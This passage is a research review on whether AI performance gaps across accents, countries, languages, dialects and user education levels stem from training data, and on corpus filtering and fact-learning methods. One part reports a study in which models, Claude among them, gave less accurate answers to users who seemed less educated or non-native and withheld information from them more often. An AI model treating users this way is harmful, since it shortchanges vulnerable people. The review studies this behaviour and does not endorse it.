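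Training on a single accent often improves recognition for speakers with that accent and worsens it for those with accents the model hasn't seen, according to *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (2026). The effect also varies with the model. In *PAREDA* (2026), which used recorded discussions of research, tuning the medium version of Whisper on one accent at a time lowered errors for all the accents tested, but tuning the large version on Australian speech made it worse at Australian speech.

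Some researchers have instead changed the model's design and kept the recordings the same. *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* (2023) gave a recogniser a separate set of learned vectors for each accent. Trained on 100 hours of speech balanced between accents, the recogniser made significantly fewer errors overall than a standard model trained on the same data. So design affects accuracy even when no accent is short of recordings, though a lower overall error rate doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between accents.

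*ACES* (2026) found that removing information about the speaker's accent from a Wav2Vec2 model's internal activity could widen the gaps between accents rather than narrow them. The model may need to detect an accent to interpret its sounds correctly.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate the two causes, a team would have to vary both in one experiment. It could train two model designs from scratch on several versions of a corpus, in which an accent makes up 1%, 10% or 50% of the speech. It would keep the total hours, number of speakers, topics, microphones and transcript accuracy the same. The team would repeat each run with different random starting points and test every model on many speakers from both groups reading the same sentences.

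If missing recordings cause the gap, it should nearly vanish at 50% in both designs. If it remains in only one design, that design is the cause. The designs could also differ in how many recordings they need, in which case the gap would close at 10% in one and only at 50% in the other. A gap that remained in both designs at 50% would suggest that the accent is harder to transcribe or that its test recordings are worse. The team could check this by asking people familiar with the accent to transcribe the same clips.

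A small version of the experiment is feasible, since Frieske and Shi trained their recognisers from scratch on only 360 hours of audiobooks. But a model trained on a few hundred hours may have too few recordings of every accent, so extra data might affect its accent gaps quite differently from those of a model trained on hundreds of thousands of hours.

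## Do gaps between countries, languages and writing styles follow the corpus?

Text models also serve some people worse than others. They recall facts about rich countries better than facts about poor ones, they often make more mistakes in small languages, and some give worse answers to people with less education. The usual explanation is again the training data. Researchers can test this more easily with text than with speech, because they can ask the same question about different countries or ask about the same fact in different words.

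Suppose a farmer in Malawi asks a chatbot in Chichewa about the country's seed subsidies and gets a wrong answer. The corpus might contain hardly anything about the subsidies, or it might cover them well in English but contain little Chichewa. Or the model might give worse answers when a user's writing suggests little schooling, a pattern it could have learned in post-training. The wrong answer would look the same in all three cases, but adding documents about Malawian farming would help only in the first.

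| Possible cause | Change only | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is rare | The country or topic | The gap closes when the model can look the fact up |
| The wording is rare | The language, dialect or spelling | The gap remains when the model has the fact in front of it |
| The model treats the user differently | The description of the user | The gap appears although the question is identical |

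If the model does treat users differently, comparing it with its base model can show whether post-training is to blame.

### National statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, changed only the country. They asked 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Gemini, for 11 national statistics such as population, unemployment and the share of parliamentary seats held by women. With about 200 countries, this came to 2,225 questions per model. They scored each answer against the World Bank's figure:

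$$\text{error} = \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the model's number and $b$ is the World Bank's. An exact answer scores 0, and an answer that is double or half the true value scores 0.5.

| Countries (Moayeri and colleagues) | Mean error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. No model was good at this task for anyone, since even the best had a mean error of 0.19.

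Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which measures error relative to the size of the numbers. A poor country might emit 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, so a guess of 0.2 has an error of 0.5. If a rich country emits 8 tonnes, a guess of 8.1 is off by the same amount but has an error of only 0.01. Carbon dioxide was one of the three statistics that contributed most to the gaps. But another was the share of energy from renewable sources, where the scoring should favour poor countries because their share tends to be high, as many households burn wood. Moayeri and colleagues also left out answers without a usable number, so a model that gave no usable number for Chad but gave one for Germany would look more even than it was.

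The best evidence that the models had trouble remembering the figures comes from one model, Cohere's Command. Its mean error was 0.416 without web search and 0.231 with it. The gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random grouping of countries would give. If the questions about poor countries were simply harder to score well on, some of the gap should have remained.

It is less clear why the models recalled less about poor countries. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the availability of training data plays a large role, but they note that the World Bank publishes these figures for nearly every country and that its tables are probably in many training sets. Models even cited the World Bank while giving wrong numbers, and the 650 answers that mentioned it had a mean error of 0.465.

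So a figure's presence in the corpus may not be enough for a model to learn it. A table lists Germany and Chad once each, but news stories, school materials and encyclopedias probably repeat Germany's population far more often than Chad's. This would fit Smith and colleagues' findings on scholarly references and Hron and colleagues' findings on how often small models need to see a fact.

Nobody counted the repetitions in this case, and most of the models had private corpora. Moayeri and colleagues did compare error with country characteristics, and found that it barely correlated with population (−0.14) or GDP (−0.19) and somewhat more strongly with output per worker (−0.40). The weak correlations for population and GDP are only weak evidence against the corpus explanation, which would predict lower errors for large countries if they get more coverage. Population and GDP are so uneven that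 a few giants like China and the United States dominate an ordinary correlation, so it reveals little about the other 200 countries.

### Newer tests of countries

The models WorldBench tested are all old now. Newer tests also find regional gaps, but they measure different things, so they can't show whether the gap in national statistics has shrunk.

*TiEBe* (2025) contains more than 23,000 questions about notable events over ten years, in 23 regions and 13 languages. All the models it tested had substantial regional gaps. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model fact-checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi studied ordinary use rather than recall in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, comparing the travel recommendations and stories that five popular models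 wrote about different places.

The most recent of these tests, *ListQA* (2026), uses factual questions whose answers are lists and groups them by the continent their Wikipedia source content covers. Models of every size and family tested did worst on Africa and Asia. The paper infers that training corpora underrepresent both continents.

That inference may be right for Africa, but it fits the rest of the ranking less well. South America was among the continents on which models did best, yet the web probably doesn't have more text about South America than about Asia. The questions may also differ in difficulty. Listing a country's provinces is easier than listing a minor director's films, and the mix of such questions may vary by continent. A version of WorldBench for lists, with the same question about every country, would avoid this problem.

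*ListQA* also illustrates how an overall score can hide a regional gap. North American content makes up 78% of the test. If African content made up 2%, scoring 20 points lower on it would reduce the overall score by only 0.4 points, which most teams would dismiss as noise.

### Matching food and clothing to documents

When a corpus is open, researchers can search the documents a model learned from. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024)USED OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model, for this reason in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably likes to eat or is wearing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures, and extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 items of clothing.

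They then looked up the documents that mention each item. A document counts as linking miso soup to Japan if it mentions both within 2,048 tokens, the most text the model could take in at once, and mentions Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. Documents with somewhat fewer mentions of Japan also count if the two terms are within two sentences of each other. From these counts they computed a score for each item and culture:

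$$\text{contribution score} = \frac{\text{documents linking the item to the culture}}{\text{all documents mentioning the item}}$$

An item counts as "memorised" for a culture if that culture's score is far higher than the scores of the other cultures for which the model wrote the same item. The usual threshold is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Thirteen cultures had no memorised food, and 65 had no memorised clothing. But memorised items were a small part of what the model wrote, even for the average culture.

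| What the model wrote (Li and colleagues) | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic items it gave to at least half of all cultures, like chicken or jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Items memorised for another culture | about 11% | about 4% |
| Vaguer versions of memorised items, like "robe" for kimono | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Items memorised for the culture in question | 4.1% | 0.8% |

The averages hide large differences. Memorised dishes made up 42.2% of the answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

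Li and colleagues attribute the generic answers to frequency. Nearly all the generic clothing items appear at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones, and the more common an item was, the more cultures the model tended to associate it with. But it isn't clear that these answers are bad, because the prompt asks what a neighbour is probably wearing, and for most people in most countries "jeans" or "a shirt" is a better guess than traditional dress. Li and colleagues accept that generic answers need not be wrong but call them uninformative. On their measure, a model would score higher if it said every Japanese neighbour was wearing a kimono, even though that would be a less accurate description of Japan.

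The model sometimes assigned items to the wrong culture, such as kimonos to South Koreans. Documents that mention kimonos, Japan and South Korea together are often about traditional clothing, fashion and Asian art, and Li and colleagues think the model generalised from contexts like these. The model assigned more of other cultures' dishes to cultures with fewer documents about food (a correlation of −0.52), and it more often misassigned dishes from cultures with more documents (0.72). If Li and colleagues' explanation is right, searching only for documents about Korea would miss the likely source of the kimono mistake, which is in documents about Japan.

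But this category also includes correct answers. The contribution score assigns biryani to India, so the model's answer counts as "cross-culture" when it associates biryani with Pakistanis, even though they eat a great deal of it. Similarly, the score assigns the hijab to Iran and not to Saudi Arabia. When two cultures share a dish, the one with more documents tends to get the higher score, so the other appears to be borrowing it.

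This means that part of the correlation between documents and memorised items is built into the method. A rarely mentioned culture can hardly win a shared dish, even if the model learned the link perfectly well from the few documents that exist. The threshold also has an odd side effect. Among six or seven values, none can be more than 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, so a dish that the model wrote for six or seven cultures can never count as memorised. (Li and colleagues use a different rule for five or fewer.)

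To check their classification, they recruited 257 annotators born in eight countries and asked whether items came from their culture or were emblematic of it. The classification agreed well with the annotators on clothing, with an F1 score of 0.845 (1 would be perfect), and moderately on food, at 0.670. However, most of the eight countries, such as the United States, China, India and Japan, have plenty of documents in the corpus, so the check provides little evidence about the cultures for which the method is most likely to go wrong.

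The study still provides stronger evidence than WorldBench because it measures both the gap and the corpus. It doesn't prove that the corpus causes the gap, because it never changes the corpus. To test that, someone would have to add documents about Trinidadian food, train the model again and see whether Trinidadian dishes appear.

### How much text a language has, and whether it is any good

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but little presence online. Developers can widen the gap, as the Olmo 3 team did by keeping only English pages.

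Page counts also overstate how much text small languages have. Developers use an automatic classifier to sort web pages by language, and even a very accurate one can fill a small corpus with mislabeled pages. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in Greenlandic. If the classifier finds all of these but also labels one in every 100,000 other pages as Greenlandic, it adds about 10,000 wrong pages, so about half of the "Greenlandic" corpus is in another language or in none. The same error rate would have a negligible effect on the English corpus because it is so much larger.

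The only reliable way to find such problems is to read some of the text. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited web-crawled datasets in many languages this way in *Quality at a Glance* and found text that was mislabelled or unusable. An audit can be small. If a speaker of the language reads 100 randomly chosen pages and finds 50 unusable, the true share is very likely between 40% and 60%, which is enough to show that the corpus has a serious problem.

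Some bad pages are in the right language, or appear to be. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and had a Wikipedia for two decades, but only one or two Greenlandic users ever contributed to it. A member of Wikimedia's language committee accepted the proposal *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* because most articles were short or unintelligible. Much of the nonsense came from machine translation, first by experimental Greenlandic tools and later by tools like Google Translate.

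Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 report from MIT, describes how Kenneth Wehr tried to rescue the site. Wehr found that many pages looked plausible only to people who couldn't read Greenlandic. They contained invented words, broken grammar and absurd factual claims. A language classifier would probably have accepted them too, since it relies on typical letters and endings.

For a language this small, Wikipedia can be one of the main bodies of text online. A machine translator trained on these pages would learn the mistakes of earlier ones, and people could then use it to write more pages. A similar loop occurs in speech recognition, where developers train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. The danger for Greenlandic is plausible but has not been measured. Still, it makes "add more text" poor advice unless a Greenlandic speaker checks the text.

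### Hallucination across languages

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no correlation across 30 languages between how often models hallucinate in a language and either its share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. The study tested 11 open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 51,133 questions. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, where 5.83% of tokens were hallucinated, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. It was highest in Hebrew, at 16.81%, even though more text is available in Hebrew than in Sindhi.

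This is the most direct evidence against the view that language gaps follow the corpus, so its method deserves a close look. People can't check answers to 51,133 questions in 30 languages, so ul Islam and colleagues trained a model to mark hallucinated tokens by comparing each answer with a Wikipedia article. They corrected for the detector's own mistakes with a formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}$$

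$H$ is the number of tokens the detector flags, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. $P$ is precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and $R$ is recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that are flagged. Suppose the detector flags 100 tokens out of 1,000, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. Then 60 of the flags are correct, and these are half of all the hallucinated tokens, so the estimated total is 120 and the estimated rate is 12%.

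The correction is sensible, but ul Islam and colleagues measured $P$ on answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. Ordinary answers probably contain fewer errors, and precision falls as errors become rarer because the detector still flags some correct text. The true rates may therefore be lower than the estimates, and by different amounts in different languages. For five languages, people also marked the errors by hand, and the estimates based on their labels correlated well with the original estimates (0.83). But those five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish) all have a lot of text, and nobody made the same check for Sindhi.

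The questions also differed between languages. GPT-4 wrote them from articles in each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions covered whatever topics Sindhi editors had written good articles on. The Sindhi questions may have been easier. The hallucination rate counts only false tokens, not missing information. Models gave shorter answers in languages they handled less well, and a short, vague answer can have a low hallucination rate and still be of little use.

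These weaknesses make the result weaker evidence against the corpus explanation than it first seems, but they don't make it evidence in favor. Ul Islam and colleagues also found more hallucination in models that officially support more languages. The correlation is high (0.88), but its p-value (0.049) is what a correlation of that size would give with only five data points, and the models came from companies that differ in many other ways.

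Other tests do find that models perform worse in languages with little text. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared the biographies with Wikipedia. Hallucination rates differed between languages, especially between those with a lot of text and those with little.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models on questions they could answer without recalling anything from training. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. They counted an answer as hallucinated if their classifier found any part of it unsupported by the passage.

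| Answers with a hallucination (Thoresen and Smart) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The languages rank in the same order for every model, and that order matches how much text each language has. The passage contained the answer, so rare facts can't explain the gap. The models must have been worse at reading or writing Icelandic, and more English documents about Iceland would presumably not have helped. Larger models gave far fewer bad answers, but even the largest gave about six times as many in Icelandic as in English.

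The classifier may account for some of this gap. Thoresen and Smart trained a separate one for each language, and in tests on Danish and German it mislabelled about 10% of tokens. They warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less text. Models also split unfamiliar words into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to flag a correct answer by mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of tokens, independently of each other, it will flag at least one token in 18% of correct ten-token answers and 33% of correct twenty-token answers. Icelandic nouns also change their endings a lot, so a correct answer may differ slightly from the wording in the passage, which might also cause false alarms.

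A better test would use questions about the same facts in every language and have speakers of each language mark the answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) does part of this by translating an existing set of factual questions, and it cites several earlier findings that models have trouble answering the same question in different languages. If a model answers a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Icelandic, the fact was evidently not too rare to learn. However, badly translated questions can make a good model score poorly.

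### Dialect, spelling and who seems to be asking

The corpus can also contain too little of some writing styles. Much web text is edited and fairly standard, while people type questions with spelling mistakes, in dialect or in a language they are still learning. A misspelled word becomes a different and usually longer series of tokens, much as an Icelandic word does. The model may have seen the standard spelling millions of times but the misspelling hardly ever.

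For dialects, the amount of text is again only part of the problem. Some online text that looks like African American English comes from people who don't speak it and are imitating or mocking it. A model that learns the dialect from such text learns a caricature along with the grammar. A simple count of documents would not separate this text from speakers' own writing. *Data Caricatures* (2025) studies how pretraining corpora represent African American English. Filters can worsen the shortage of dialect text if they treat it as low-quality writing.

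*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that language models judged people differently because they used African American English. Having little training text in a dialect should make a model misunderstand its speakers, but it is a less obvious explanation for prejudice against them, because a model must in some sense recognise a dialect before it can judge people by it. So a lack of text can't be the only cause. More likely, the model learned associations between the dialect and what people write about its speakers, and adding more text of the same kind could strengthen those associations.

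These findings date from early 2024 and concern older models. Developers may have since trained against this kind of prejudice, but a model that answers politely when asked directly about a group may still rank a job application written in dialect lower. A retest should therefore compare the model's decisions about matched texts, not just its answers to direct questions about the group.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested how models answer when given some information about the person asking. All the models gave worse answers to users with less education, weaker English or both. The largest drops were for people with less formal education who were also not native speakers. Among users from outside the United States, the difference was much smaller for those with more formal education, so foreign origin alone doesn't explain the pattern.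 Anthropic's Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

Rare facts are a poor explanation for this, because a chemistry question needs the same facts whoever asks it. The paper suggests that post-training may be responsible. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer simpler or more agreeable answers for users who seem less educated, the model may learn to be less accurate with those users. Models also seem to learn to refuse questions in post-training, since base models mostly continue the text.

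But pretraining could produce some of the same behaviour. In real documents, a question from someone who says they left school early may get different replies than one from a professor. If forum users gave such people shorter or less careful answers, a model would learn to do the same. Giving the base model and the finished model the same questions, with the same descriptions of the user, would show where any gap in the finished model came from. If the base model already has the gap, it came from the corpus. Otherwise it came from post-training.

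The causes are harder to separate in real conversations because people rarely say how educated they are, so the model has to infer it, partly from spelling and grammar. A question full of typos may get a bad answer because the model misinterpreted it, or because the model interpreted it correctly but inferred that the writer wouldn't notice a careless reply.

A team could separate these by varying the spelling and the user's stated education independently. It could take questions that the model usually answers correctly and write each one in clean and in misspelled English, then put each version after a sentence in which the user claims to be a professor, and again after one in which the user claims to have left school at 14. If the model does equally badly on misspelled questions from both users, it is probably misreading them. If it does well on the professor's misspelled questions and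 badly on the school leaver's clean ones, the errors come from the user's stated education rather than the spelling.

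## Does cleaning or rebalancing the corpus remove the errors?

Deleting mistakes from the corpus should stop the model from copying them, as it did with Whisper's speaker names. Repeating rare pages should help only with rare facts, and neither repair should help with facts the corpus lacks. Any repair that changes only one thing is therefore also a test of the three explanations, but most filters change several things at once.

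### How filters choose text

Rule-based filters mostly count simple features of the text, such as the number of words in a line. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules used to make C4, a widely used corpus, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The rules drop lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark. They also drop whole documents that have fewer than five sentences or contain any word from a list of banned words. Together they cut the English text in the snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion.

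One simple filtering rule can remove about half of the text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied some common rules separately to a sample of Common Crawl. Requiring at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" or "with" left 50.4% of the text, and a limit on repetition left 45.3%. A full set of rules left 13%, which deduplication and a quality classifier then reduced to 2.1%.

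Quality classifiers, like the one used for Olmo 3, learn to tell a set of good text from an ordinary crawl, and developers favour the pages that score highest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a perfect classifier would give a page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where the two $p$'s are how common such a page is in the good set and in the crawl. A page scores well if it is common in the good set and also if it is rare in the crawl. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the good set and 20% of the crawl, while chemistry lessons make up 2% and 1%. Recipes then score 0.33 and chemistry lessons 0.67, although the good set contains five times as many recipes.

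Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected this way. Stricter filters generally raised the models' scores on school science questions. But for most of the good sets they tried, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the good set, sometimes worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing noise, and that the selected text doesn't closely resemble the good set.

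The noise that quality filters remove probably includes few false statements. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web pages. Its scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets rated as factually reliable did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from outlets rated as unreliable. With that many articles, a gap of about two percentage points between the two distributions would have been significant. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so many articles from the unreliable ones may have been true. Still, a filter that scores both groups about the same is unlikely to remove many falsehoods. If a model improves after such filtering, that is poor evidence that falsehoods caused its earlier errors.

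### What filters remove

The GPT-3 filter was much more sensitive to an article's subject than to the wealth or location of the school that published it. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers on a scale of 0 to 100. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Schools in rural, poorer and less educated areas got lower scores on average, but the effects were small. Scores were one point higher where home values were twice as high, and all the measured traits of schools and their areas together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

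C4's list of banned words came from a search engine's autocomplete feature and contains words such as "sex". Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the documents the list removed and grouped them by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, and others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the removed documents were about three times as long as the rest. This is to be expected, because one banned word is enough to discard a whole document and a long document has more chances to contain one.

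The list also removed 42% of documents classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English. These figures depend on a dialect classifier trained on tweets, which works badly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American English checked C4 documents that the same classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents it scored at 50 to 60% probability, but in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the removed documents classified as African American English were therefore probably spam, which a filter should remove.

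The banned-word filter also explains little of the overall shortage of African American English in C4, since the dialect made up only 0.11% of documents before that step and 0.07% after it. But newer filters also tend to remove the dialect disproportionately. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 automatic filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the educational pages in FineWeb, has about one thirtieth of FineWeb's share of documents in the dialect.

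A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested two word lists and two toxicity classifiers as filters for offensive text on sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including one on how doctors examine warts. This probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

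Stranisci and colleagues also report that a list of sexual words flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. But they calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates don't measure how much of all text about women the list would remove.

None of these audits trained a model on the removed text, so they can't show how much removing it matters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) comes closer. It deliberately removed text on a chosen subject before training, and extra computing power then improved the models' predictions on that subject more slowly than it did for models trained on everything. An accidental gap of the same size should have a similar effect.

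Even an unbiased filter would harm rare knowledge. Suppose a filter about as strict as the one behind OLMo 2's web text keeps one page in ten, regardless of subject. A fact that appears on 300 pages will almost certainly survive, but a fact that appears on three has a 73% chance of disappearing ($0.9^3$). If it disappears, a model trained on the filtered text can only guess it. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues is about missing facts of this kind.

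Deleting data more precisely should do less damage, but documents may be too large a unit for this. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ranked a small model's training documents by their estimated contribution to its toxic language. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 21%. Penalising only the most toxic clusters of tokens during training, about 2% of all tokens, cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten with little harm to fluency. False statements would be harder to target this way, because a wrong date looks just like a right one.

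### When unfiltered text wins

Filters also leave less text to train on. A developer with enough computing power will run out of filtered text and have to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition. Mohri and colleagues tested whether training on unfiltered text eventually produces a better model.

One study compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Models of different sizes were trained on each version for different lengths of time, then tested on how well they predicted three other collections of text. The smallest models, with 15 million parameters, predicted worse throughout training when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered versions. Among models with 330 million parameters or more, those trained on the unfiltered sample started out worse but overtook those trained on all five filtered versions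 after enough training.

The filtered versions were at a severe disadvantage by then. A run of 10 billion tokens repeats the whole sample 15 times but the most strictly filtered version about 700 times, which no developer does today. With larger samples, the unfiltered text also needed more passes to outperform the filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through 670 million tokens to beat the model trained on text filtered with the full set of rules, about three passes through 2 billion, and about ten through 10 billion.

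Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a 240-trillion-token crawl and estimated that unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at about $10^{30}$ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, and their samples were at least 24,000 times smaller than the crawl. Most developers should still filter for now.

Other experiments suggest they should filter less strictly as they get more computing power. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of one already cleaned corpus to keep rose from the top 3% to the top 10%. The fitted trend is

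$$F_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.14}$$

where $F_{\text{opt}}$ is the best share to keep and $C$ is the computing power. Ten times the computing power therefore raises the best share by about 38%. On a second corpus, the exponent was 0.25 and the rise about 78%. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also found that unfiltered text without repetition beat strictly filtered text with repetition, but that something in between was probably better than either.

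Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk, including web pages with the words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, even when they outnumbered the normal ones. A scrambled page about Paris still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together. Documents made of random letters did little lasting harm to the larger models. These documents were separate from the real text, so a model could learn to recognise them and treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues, whose runs diverged, found that random tokens can ruin training, but they mixed the noise into real text.

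These results count against the idea that junk does lasting harm to large models. They are much less informative about false statements, because the experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether their answers are true. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents give it. They think the web contains few such documents, and checked this on a small scale by searching Common Crawl for pages on exam questions in four subjects.

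| Subject (Mohri and colleagues) | Pages supporting the right answer, per question | Pages contradicting it, per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

A language model judged the pages, and these are textbook subjects, on which few people publish wrong answers. The ratio could be much worse for miracle cures or local politicians. Even a good average can include a few questions for which the only relevant page is wrong.

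### Lowering the probability of common answers

Developers can also keep the corpus and change how much the model learns from each fact. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. In their example, "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model that ignores the brand and always continues "shoes are" with "red" will be right 1,000 times out of 1,001. Training does little to correct the remaining error, so the model still completes "Brand B shoes are" with "red".

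Simply training on the sentence about Brand B again might not be enough, because "red" already has most of the probability. PretrainRL therefore lowers the probability of the common wrong answer while raising that of the right one. For each type of question, such as capitals or composers, Liu, Lv and colleagues listed the 20 answers the model tended to give most often. They then paired the right answer to each question with five wrong ones from the list, and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. Its loss for one pair is

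$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{true}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{true}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{false}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{false}})}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives an answer to the question, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. A model can therefore reduce it by making "red" less likely without making "blue" any more likely, and some other wrong colour may take over. To prevent this, PretrainRL adds the ordinary next-token loss on the true statement.

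Despite its name, the method starts after ordinary pretraining. Liu, Lv and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 and Llama 3 base models, using question sets that mostly cover obscure facts.

| Accuracy (Liu, Lv and colleagues) | Before | Next-token training only | DPO only | PretrainRL (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| PopQA, Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
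| PopQA, Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |
| Wikidata, Qwen3-4B | 20.7% | 37.4% | 33.8% | 46.2% |
| Wikidata, Qwen3-8B | 24.0% | 31.5% | 38.5% | 47.6% |
| Wikidata, Llama3-8B | 27.6% | 53.2% | 54.4% | 64.7% |

The column for next-token training gives the results of simply training the model on more copies of rare facts. Accuracy rose in five of the six cases, often by a lot, and fell in the other. Adding the wrong answers improved on these results in all six cases. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucinations by repeating examples, but they did it by making the model overconfident about a few of them.

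The models probably memorised most of the new answers behind these gains, because the training facts came from the same question sets as the tests. Memorisation is useful to a developer who has a list of facts the model should know, but the gains don't show that the model invents less about facts that aren't on the list.

The results support the view that rarity causes errors, since accuracy rose without anyone deleting a false statement. Support for the crowding-out explanation is weaker. Liu, Lv and colleagues took the wrong answers from the models' own output and didn't count how often those answers appear in the training data. The method worked less well when they instead chose wrong answers by their popularity in PopQA. Hu and colleagues similarly found that models don't simply pick the more famous of two scientists.

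It is also unclear whether the models had already learned the right answers, as Liu, Lv and colleagues suggest. In their example, a model was asked what Yungay is the capital of. It ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$. Someone who had never heard of Yungay might guess that answer from the name, so the ranking doesn't show that the model had learned it.

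The training also had side effects. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 83.6 to 81.0 on school mathematics, though it rose on harder mathematics. Liu, Lv and colleagues say there was no noticeable overall decline, which seems to understate these drops. Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse, reducing the school mathematics score to 0.5.

They also argue that this training should come before post-training, when the model is easier to change. But the finished chat version of Qwen3-4B gained 22.5 points on PopQA, nearly as much as the base model's 24.6, so someone who has only the finished model could probably use the method too.

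### Preparing a model for noise

Guo and colleagues leave the noise in the corpus and try to make the model less sensitive to it. Before training the model on real text, they train it briefly on token sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random parameters. Each token depends on earlier ones, so the model can learn to detect such patterns even though the sequences look like nonsense.

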